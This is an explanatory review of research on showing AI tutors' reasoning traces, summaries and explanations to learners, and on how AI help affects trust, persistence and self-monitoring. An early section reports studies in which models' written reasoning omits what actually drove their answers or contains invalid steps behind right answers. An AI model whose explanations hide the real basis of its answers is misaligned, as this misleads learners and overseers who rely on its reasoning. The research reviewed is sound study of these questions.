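The text that a language model writes while solving 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 is only about the equation, whereas a good explanation of a hint also describes the learner's habits. Developers can display this text with little extra work because the model produces it anyway. Reading it could teach a learner how to check an answer, but it could also mislead her about the equation or her own ability.

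### What appears on the screen

Users often don't see a model's full reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of the trace, while DeepSeek lets users read the full trace of its R1 model. A tutor can also ask a language model to explain an existing answer, which requires no trace.

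Palod and colleagues print all three kinds of text for one calculus problem. The trace is several hundred words long. It includes a shortcut for a certain type of integral, a question about whether the shortcut is always valid, and a second derivation to check it. The summary simply applies the shortcut and replaces most of the remaining work with "After performing the necessary calculations". The explanation written afterwards is a tidy proof. Someone who read only the summary or the proof would not know that the shortcut had been questioned and checked.

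### Why the text may not match how the model got its answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it is a true record of how the model reached its answer. Training does not ensure this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepSeek trained a predecessor of R1 by rewarding right answers in the right format, whatever the trace contained. The paper also cites experiments in which plausible reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer. In one, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), the right answer to every sample question in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

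Summaries and later explanations are further removed from the original computation. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, an OpenAI model summarised traces from DeepSeek R1, and a different DeepSeek model wrote the explanations. It was told to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

For someone learning algebra, whether the steps are valid matters more than whether they show how the model found the answer. She can learn from any valid solution, meaning one in which each step follows from those before it. Puduppully and colleagues tested validity by training very small language models on artificial word problems, whose solutions software can check line by line. On problems of familiar difficulty, right answers almost always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of right answers came with invalid steps.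 More than half of these invalid solutions had no errors in arithmetic or form but used the wrong quantities.

In one of their problems, for example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Because both numbers are 21, a solution that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands still gets the right total. A pupil who copied this step would learn a wrong method.

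Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. These models never produced a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar difficulty. The experiments did not measure faithfulness, and the models were far smaller than those in today's tutors. Linear equations are easy for current models, so the traces our learner sees will probably be valid. The risk of an invalid trace is greater with unusual or difficult problems, where she is also less likely to notice a bad step.

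### Thinking aloud as teaching

The educational case for showing a tutor's reasoning comes from cognitive apprenticeship, which Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman described in the late 1980s. An apprentice tailor can watch a master cut cloth, but a pupil watching a teacher solve an equation sees only the lines on the board. The teacher therefore thinks aloud, including about wrong turns and how she noticed them. She then coaches pupils as they solve problems themselves, and gradually withdraws her help.

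Traces contain more checking than ordinary worked solutions. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) collected traces from seven openly available models on about 3,100 mathematics problems and had another language model classify each step. Steps that checked or criticised something made up 18.8% of the traces, but only 5.4% of the solutions the models then wrote for the user. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering often alternate between exploring and checking, while other models mostly carry out steps.

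Some of these checks are weak, however. In an example from Zoumpoulidi and colleagues about a mechanic's earnings on two days, the model writes "Let me double-check my calculations" and then repeats the same sums. Repeating them could catch a multiplication error, but it would probably miss a misread question. Substituting x = 7 into the original equation is a better check because it does not reuse the badly expanded bracket. Long traces can also give a false impression of care. In the same data, trace length was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer, perhaps because models write more on problems they are less able to solve.

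A trace is also not written for a beginner. A teacher can demonstrate a mistake that her pupils often make. A strong language model is unlikely to forget to multiply the 2 by 3 in 3(x − 2), so its trace is unlikely to show how to recover from that mistake. Developers could instruct the model to make the mistake, but it may not be good at imitating beginners.

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested how well a language model imitates students thinking aloud, using 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems aloud. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a student's remark and asked it to continue as a novice. After a remark as short as "Two atoms", it wrote a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. It also estimated the students' chance of getting the next step right at 69% on average, but they got about 36% right. With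 more information about the problem and the student's work, its average estimate rose to 83%.

The prompts were deliberately minimal, so better instructions or newer models might improve the results. Coherence is fine in a demonstration, since human experts also think aloud more coherently than novices. But a tutor that overestimates its learner this much is likely to skip steps she needs.

There is little evidence on whether learners who read traces start checking their own work. The closest result is from the preliminary experiment described earlier, in which students learning R understood the concepts better when an assistant gave its reasoning step by step. Better understanding does not show that students formed a habit of checking, so researchers would also need to count how often learners check their answers once they no longer have the tutor. Reading traces may not be enough to build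 that habit, since pupils in the predator-and-prey experiment learned more when they interpreted the results themselves than when they were given an interpretation. Cognitive apprenticeship also starts with a demonstration and then moves to supervised practice.

### Can readers tell when an answer is wrong?

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people recognise wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects, but most could not solve problems this hard. R1's answer was right on four and wrong on four. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each judgement they got right.

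Five groups of 25 people saw different material. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that gave reasons for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
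| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. The figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. One-sided explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but acceptance of wrong answers rose by less than four points.

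People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations both judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Yet the abstract also describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for the answer alone, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation, although the introduction says that traces increased it.

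The groups were small, so even the apparent benefits are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers and 100 of right ones. Even if the judgements were independent, two groups would have to differ by roughly 13 or 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The trace's effect on right answers (14.6 points) is barely above that threshold, and the two-sided explanation's effect on wrong answers (7.3 points) is well below it. The real threshold is higher because one person's judgements tend to resemble one another.

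Two-sided explanations are still promising for tutors because they can show a learner what to check. In the calculus example, the reasons against the answer include a sign error that would have led to another of the multiple-choice options. For our equation, the tutor could point out that anyone who multiplies only the x by 3 will get x = 7. But people accepted fewer right answers with the two-sided explanation than with the trace. If a tutor is almost always right about school algebra, its two-sided explanations would mostly raise doubts about right answers.

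The experiment also gives a reason to doubt people's sense that they have followed an explanation. After each problem, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). Traces that seemed clear may have persuaded people without helping them judge the answer, though people may also have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

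### What persuades readers and what they miss

Before chatbots became common, researchers had found that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. As Palod and colleagues note, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Those earlier systems did narrower tasks than chatbots do, such as deciding whether a text was positive or negative.

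*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern with text from modern chatbots. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 adults eight factual questions that most people get wrong, and answers from a fictional AI assistant that was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The explanations were arguments for the answer, so they resemble Palod's one-sided explanations more than a trace full of doubts and checks.

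Explanations also made people more confident in their answers and less curious. When the assistant's answer was wrong, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, compared with 27.6% if they saw one. The drop was similar for right answers. For learners, this drop may matter more than the change in agreement, because asking a question is one way to discover a misunderstanding.

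Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that came with consistent explanations. They still agreed with 69.7% of those that came with contradictory ones, though many people presumably noticed the contradictions.

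Links to sources protected people from wrong answers better than explanations did. When answers came without an explanation, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Our learner can check any proposed value of x against an even better source, the original equation.

Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one explanation of an AI system's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues also examined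 unaltered explanations from six models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw.

These percentages come from moral judgements, which have no answer key, so they may not apply to algebra. But a missing step could do particular harm in algebra. A summary that goes straight from 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 to x = 11 leaves out the expansion our learner gets wrong. The summary is accurate, but it gives her no line to compare with her own 3x − 2.

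Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with cautious words such as "might" and in 40.5% of those with words such as "definitely". These figures seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms when the tone was confident. Tone hardly changed readers' agreement with the judgements or their trust in the system. A confident tone may therefore discourage checking even when it doesn't make readers trust the system more.

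Training may not protect people from being misled by an AI's reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. GPT-4 gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the trained tutors judged wrongly in 66.0% of cases if they saw the advice alone and in 75.0% if they also saw written reasoning. For the people recruited online, the figures were 75.5% and 79.7%. Written reasoning also made both groups less likely to reject good advice. Overall, it did not significantly improve accuracy, and people took longer over each judgement.

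The untrained group did better overall with AI help because they followed the advice more often, and the advice was usually right. This is weak evidence about expertise, since without AI the trained tutors were no more accurate than the untrained group. But it suggests that developers should not count on teachers to catch an AI tutor's mistakes by reading its reasoning.

Readers of an AI's reasoning may also give too little weight to information that only they have. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had relevant information and knew that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect. A learner may likewise know, when her tutor does not, that she guessed a step or copied it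 from a friend, and a convincing page of algebra could lead her to ignore this.

### Believing the answer and understanding the method

These experiments tested how well people judged an AI system's answers or reasoning. A learner also has to judge her own understanding, and an explanation can affect the two judgements differently. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) similarly distinguishes monitoring the system from monitoring oneself. In the experiment, 4,302 people decided whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Explanations of the AI's predictions improved their performance. The explanations also made people more likely to correct a wrong first impression, even when the AI's prediction was also wrong.

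That is self-monitoring in a limited sense, because people were reconsidering their answer to the current case. A learner needs to know whether she could handle the next case alone. Suppose the learner would solve only one in four similar equations without help. She rates her confidence in the answer x = 11 and in her own ability, reads a clear trace, and rates both again.

| Judgement | Confidence before reading | Confidence after reading | Accurate figure |
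|---|---|---|---|
| "x = 11 is right" | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1 |
| "I could solve the next one alone" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The trace has given her good reason to believe the answer, since she can follow each step and see that both sides equal 27. Her error about the answer has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.01. But her error about her own ability has grown from 0.25 to 0.65, because she took the ease of following the steps as a sign that she could produce them. She only had to recognise that 3x − 6 was right to follow the trace, but she will have to remember to multiply both terms herself when she solves the next equation.

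Psychologists have found similar illusions of understanding without AI. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of familiar devices, such as zips, lower after trying to explain how they worked. A learner who reads a fluent trace could overestimate her understanding because she hasn't had to explain the steps herself. The steps are also still in her short-term memory when she finishes reading. In 1991, Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky proposed this as a reason immediate judgements of learning are less accurate than delayed ones.

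Making the tutor more accurate would not solve this problem. The learner would see fewer wrong answers, but also fewer contradictions that make her stop and think. A correct and very clear solution may be the kind most likely to make her overestimate her own ability. None of the experiments on AI explanations described here compared people's confidence in their own ability with their results on a later unaided test, so the size of this effect is unknown. Kim and colleagues measured confidence in the answer, and Palod and colleagues asked whether people understood how the AI had reached it.

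The tutor's reasoning trace can make a learner's self-assessment more accurate if she has already tried the problem, because seeing 3x − 6 where she wrote 3x − 2 shows her what she got wrong.

Regular feedback can also correct a misleading impression, at least when people are judging an AI system. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, based on its stated confidence, and found out after each round whether their judgement was correct. Among those whose AI was overconfident, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Our learner can get this kind of feedback on the tutor's answers by substituting them into the equation. To test her own understanding in the same way, she has to predict whether she can solve another equation and then try it without the trace, preferably after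 a delay.

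## How learners come to rely on the tutor's judgement

Learners can best find out whether they understand a method by trying the next problem alone, but a tutor that is always available gives them a reason not to. Suppose our learner gets stuck on 4(x − 1) = 3x + 2. Finding her own mistake could take five minutes and might not work, while a hint takes two seconds. She copies the step from the hint, gets x = 6 and sees a green tick. The tick shows only that the answer is right, but it feels like proof that she can expand brackets, so she doesn't test herself. The next time she is stuck, she asks sooner. After a few weeks, she may stop checking her own lines for mistakes because she expects the tutor to flag them.

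There is evidence for most of these steps, though none of the studies below follows learners through all of them. The evidence is strongest that people take easy help and then do worse without it. It is less clear whether they also stop monitoring themselves, because most of the experiments measured scores and only a few asked people how well they thought they were doing.

### Clicking through hints

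Older tutoring systems usually give hints in stages. For 3(x − 2), a learner might first see a reminder about brackets, then a statement that the 3 multiplies both terms, and finally the line 3x − 6. Designers expected learners to stop asking for hints once they knew enough to carry on. In *Limitations of Student Control* (2000), Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found that students using a geometry tutor tended to wait a long time before asking for help. They then focused on the most specific hints and ignored the general ones.

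Using hints only to get answers became known as hint abuse. In 2004, Aleven and colleagues built a model of productive and unproductive help-seeking and applied it to records of students' work. It classed 72% of all the students' actions as unproductive, including hurrying and failing to ask for help when it would have been useful. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as the share of help-seeking that amounts to gaming the system, which is narrower than what the model measured. Some of these students misjudged what they needed by relying on the tutor too much, and others by relying on it too little.

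"Gaming the system" includes hint abuse and trying one answer after another until the software accepts one. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Ryan Baker and colleagues compared gaming with other off-task behavior, such as chatting, and found that gaming was much more strongly associated with poor learning than any other kind. How often students gamed the system was as closely related to their final test scores as their earlier knowledge of the subject was. Frequent gamers also scored lower than students who started with similar knowledge but never gamed the system.

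That comparison weakens but doesn't refute the objection that gaming is only a symptom of being weak at the subject. A student who finds the lessons baffling may click through the hints because nothing else works. Students can also learn from the last hint. Benjamin Shih and colleagues (2008) treated it as a worked example and found that students who spent longer thinking after reading it tended to learn more. For example, a student who clicks quickly to reach 3x − 6 may still work out afterwards where the 6 came from.

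Even slight obstacles to asking for help seem to reduce unproductive requests, as they did in an experiment by Charles Murray and Kurt VanLehn (2005) that Kobler and colleagues cite. Chatbots have made asking easier. An older tutor had answers only to its own problems and took several clicks to give one, while a chatbot can solve almost any school problem after a single message.

### Better practice and worse tests

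In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how practising with AI affects learning, using a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and then they took a test without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their usual materials, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or a guarded tutor based on the same model. The guarded tutor gave hints instead of answers. Its instructions contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

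Koch summarises the results for the two groups with AI. The guarded tutor's test result comes from the experiment itself.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Unaided test score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who used the guarded tutor solved more than twice as much in practice as classmates who worked without AI, but learned no more than they did. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools were working, and that the guarded tutor was working extremely well.

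Part of the open chatbot's harm may have come from bad teaching. GPT-4 got only about half of the problems right when it wasn't given the solutions, so some students were copying wrong methods. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove the bad teaching but also make copying a more reliable way to finish the exercise.

Students in both groups misjudged their own learning. In surveys, those who used the open chatbot did not think it had made them learn less. Those who used the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the test, but they had not. Holding back answers therefore prevented the damage to test scores but did not give students an accurate view of what they had learned. This is some of the most direct evidence that successful practice feels like understanding, although a survey question about how a test went is a much cruder measure than confidence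 ratings for each answer.

### Fewer signs of checking

In *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (2025), Yizhou Fan and colleagues looked for changes in how students work. They randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with ChatGPT, a human expert to chat to, writing tools that included a checklist, or no extra support. The students with ChatGPT improved their essays most, but the four groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic, how well they could apply that knowledge elsewhere, or how interested they were in the task.

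The groups did differ in how they regulated their work. Software recorded the students' actions, and the researchers classified these as planning, monitoring, evaluating and so on, then compared how often each occurred and in what order. This appears to be the experiment mentioned earlier from Ji and Tan's review, in which students with ChatGPT showed less metacognitive activity than those with a task list.

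Like other logs, these records show what students did but not why. A student who silently compared ChatGPT's suggestion with her own paragraph and rejected half of it might leave the same record as one who skimmed the reply. Opening a checklist, by contrast, is recorded as an action that looks like monitoring, even if the student gives it little thought.

"Laziness" is an interpretation. The students may have let ChatGPT do the checking because it did it well, which is sensible if the aim is a good essay but a problem if the aim is to learn to write one. The equal learning scores are also evidence against a strong version of the claim, though with about 29 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

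Surveys of adults at work suggest a similar pattern. In one by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, which Koch describes, 319 people reported on 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. They reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they trusted the AI more, and more effort when they were confident in their own ability. So people who doubt themselves may be the least likely to check the AI's work, though they need to at least as much as others do. Confidence can also cause the opposite error. In an experiment with 249 people that Koch also cites, those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

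### Judging work done with help

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked people to judge their own results after working with AI. In the first study, 246 people used a language model to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than earlier test-takers who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points, a bias of +0.2 on the calibration scale used earlier. A second study with 452 people produced the same pattern.

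On tests like this, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most. When people used AI, they overestimated their scores by broadly similar amounts, whatever their results. Koch argues that the AI gives everyone polished work and that people judge themselves by the polish. People who knew more about AI were also more confident and judged their scores less accurately. This is only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that understanding how the software works will be enough to keep users' confidence in check.

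The first study compared its participants with past test-takers instead of randomly assigning some people to work alone, so the four-point error does not by itself show that AI caused the overconfidence. People overestimate themselves without AI too. The participants were estimating the scores they got with AI's help, and Fernandes and colleagues did not test how well people could predict their results without it.

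An experiment on planning gives better evidence that advice itself raises confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports two studies in which people planned four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each one. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see advice written by GPT-4. Those who asked for it had less confidence in themselves beforehand and more in the AI. Because this choice makes the results hard to interpret, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people in the second study to receive advice or not. Receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

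People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, so some of their increase in confidence may have been justified rather than a sign of worse calibration. But the researchers had deliberately removed an important step from every piece of advice, and people who relied on it tended to leave that step out of their own plans. They had not checked whether their fuller plans were complete. The final question was "How confident were you in planning this event?", which people who had just received help could reasonably answer by thinking of the finished plan. They might have answered differently if asked about planning the next event without help.

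### After the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 15 increasingly difficult fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip a problem at any time, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

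The second experiment repeated the first with an easy test at the start, and the third used questions on reading passages. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
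| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large difference in the first row is not reliable. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who couldn't do fractions, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. The researchers saw the problem and based exclusions in the second experiment on the opening test, which everyone took without AI. The drop in performance shrank from 17 percentage points to six. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

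That leaves the reading experiment as the main evidence that AI reduces persistence. The researchers also counted an answer as a skip if it came within five seconds, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. The difference was clear, but participants lost nothing by giving up on a question. Skipping can also reflect good self-monitoring, as when someone recognises that a problem is beyond her and moves on.

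Another feature of the fraction experiments may explain some of the advantage of the people without AI. Whenever anyone submitted a wrong answer, the correct solution appeared. People who worked alone made more mistakes, so they saw more of these solutions, each at a moment when it could correct a misunderstanding. Even so, AI help would not be harmless, because learners who copy right answers miss this feedback.

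At the end of the second experiment, people with AI said how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Solved alone at the end | Skipped at the end | Change in solving since the opening test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

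People who asked the AI for answers may have done poorly partly because they were less able or less determined to begin with. The results therefore don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe. The 37 people who ignored the AI solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than those who never had it, although both groups did all the work themselves. The most likely reason is that people who turn down answers are more able or more determined than average. The groups had similar scores on the opening test, but it had only three easy problems and could not have detected much of a difference.

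Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up sooner. After getting answers in seconds, they may come to feel that ordinary effort takes too long. They may also miss the chance to find out what they can do, which people learn by struggling with problems and sometimes succeeding. The second explanation is about self-monitoring, but it remains a hypothesis because the results cover solving and skipping problems, not confidence. People also took the tests straight after losing access to the AI. However, Liu, Christian and colleagues cite an experiment by André Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI, so the effect on performance, at least, may not always fade quickly.

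### Tutors in real courses

Two studies from October 2026 show how hard it is to measure these effects outside an experiment lasting a few minutes. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland worked on both. Liu wanted to release them together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), an article in the Hechinger Report, an education news site.

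*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly assigned 30 instructors at Maryland, with 2,379 students between them, to teach with or without a study assistant in the course website. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on the instructor's own materials. Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. It also lowered recorded participation, such as quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated loss in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Estimated losses were more than twice as large among students who were the first in their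 family to attend university.

Only about 15% of the students with access to the tutor ever used it, which casts doubt on reading these figures as evidence that it replaced students' own work on a large scale. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such large effects are not credible with so little use. A rough calculation supports him. If the whole loss came through the students who used the tutor, their grades would have had to fall by around two standard deviations, enough to put an average student in the bottom 3% of the class, even though about 40% of them had only one session.

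Something else may have caused most of the difference. With 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders or courses with fewer online quizzes could have shifted the averages by chance. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, quotes the university's provost, one of the paper's ten authors, as saying the paper has no clear findings. The university has put off a wider release.

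Students' requests are more informative about self-monitoring than their grades are. In 73.8% of requests, students wanted information, explanations or solutions, and in 11.3% they wanted practice or help preparing for a test. Only 0.7% of requests were for feedback on their own work, which learners seek when they have produced something and want to check it. The assistant had a mode that guided students to an answer instead of giving it, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term.

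The other study followed 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a mathematics practice website. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped with each step by text, by voice or on a shared whiteboard. According to Barshay, pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. Half the pupils reached that level of use.

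Nobody randomly assigned those pupils to do more problems, and the ones who did may have been keener on mathematics anyway. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, explains in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) that its evaluations compare users of a tool with similar non-users. This can adjust for earlier test scores but not for every difference in motivation. The positive result therefore comes from a weaker design than the negative one, although few people used the tool in the study with the negative result. The two studies also differ in the pupils' ages, the subjects and the role of the teacher, and neither shows whether students became better or worse at judging their own understanding.

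*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a third trial, which followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In their remedial mathematics lessons, some of them used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them but did not solve problems for them. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI.

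Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but they messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Many of their messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reports that many had tried to get answers from it and largely stopped using it when it responded with questions. Guardrails had prevented pupils from getting answers from the tutor, but hadn't made them curious about their mistakes. Aleven and colleagues found similar help avoidance, alongside hint abuse, twenty years earlier.

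Students often use AI tutors when they have the least time to learn from them. Kobler and colleagues analysed 500 conversations (12,650 messages) from university courses in biochemistry, medical science, data science and computer science. When a tutor was optional, 59% of a semester's use could fall in a single exam week. When an assistant was part of the coursework, students often pasted in whole assignment questions. How a course used the tool predicted these habits better than the tool's design did. This makes it harder to blame answer-seeking on students' character, but the comparison is loose because the courses also differed in subject and level.

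### Studies in which AI helped

Ji and Tan's review is more encouraging. All nine studies of learning-oriented AI in the review reported some benefit for metacognition. Of the 13 studies of general-purpose AI, mostly ChatGPT, eight reported only benefits, three reported only harm and two reported both. The benefits were clearest where teachers had trained students to use the AI or had given them prompts written for the task. Eighteen of the 22 studies met at least four of the five criteria in a standard check of research quality.

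Nine out of nine is still weaker evidence than it sounds. Ji and Tan accepted only journal articles that discussed AI's effect on metacognition in their results or conclusions. That rule could exclude an experiment like Bastani's, which measured test scores, even if it revealed a lot about reliance. Researchers who find no effect on metacognition may also never publish an article that qualifies. The search ended in June 2025, so the review doesn't cover later work. The sorting into positive and negative isn't entirely reliable either, since the introduction cites one study as evidence that AI can inhibit metacognition, but the table of results lists only benefits for that study.

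In five of the studies, the main outcome was metacognitive awareness, which researchers usually measure by asking students how well they plan, monitor and evaluate their work. Answering accurately requires self-monitoring, the very ability in doubt. If a tutor has been catching a student's mistakes for a month, she may sincerely agree that she notices when something is wrong, because the tutor brings her mistakes to light. She would give the same answer whether she had learned to check her work or had stopped checking it. The two studies that compared students' judgements with their performance disagreed, as described earlier. One favoured AI and the other went against it.

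Self-reports show what students believe about their studying, but confidence can rise while results stay the same. UMass Amherst describes a comparison of two sections of an economics course. The instructor encouraged the 29 students in one section to use AI and barred the 28 in the other from using it. AI raised students' engagement and confidence but did not affect their exam scores. Because there was only one section in each group, other differences between the sections could also explain the results.

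Some experiments with exams have found gains. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports on a randomised experiment by Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke, in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with money at stake. Some had only a textbook, and others also had a tutor based on GPT-4. Access to the tutor improved learning, and students did not read less to make room for it. These students knew an exam was coming and had a reason to do well in it, whereas the people in Liu, Christian and colleagues' experiments had no such reason and did not know they were about to lose the AI. A learner who expects to work alone later may use help differently from one who only wants to finish the task, which would explain why similar software helps in one experiment and harms in another. No experiment described here has tested this directly.

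The wider literature is just as divided. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers relevant to schools and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect, none of which tested effects on pupils in American schools. AI clearly improved students' work while they had access to it, but the results were mixed once they worked alone. Tools that guided students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots.

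### Help and transparency are different things

Nearly all of these experiments varied whether people could get help, or what kind of help they got, but not how much of the tutor's workings they could see. They show that learners may defer to a tutor, but not that transparency causes or reduces deference. The students with Bastani's open chatbot could ask for a full solution with every step laid out, and they still learned less, but this doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse with bare answers.

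Bastani's guarded tutor comes closest to a test, because it let students see less of the solution than the open chatbot did. Its users avoided the loss on the unaided exam, but it is unclear whether hiding the tutor's reasoning about the problem helped them, because its hints were also more accurate. The guarded tutor had been given the correct solutions and the teachers' advice. It also showed students nothing more about themselves than the open chatbot did, such as an estimate of their skills or a record of the help they had used.

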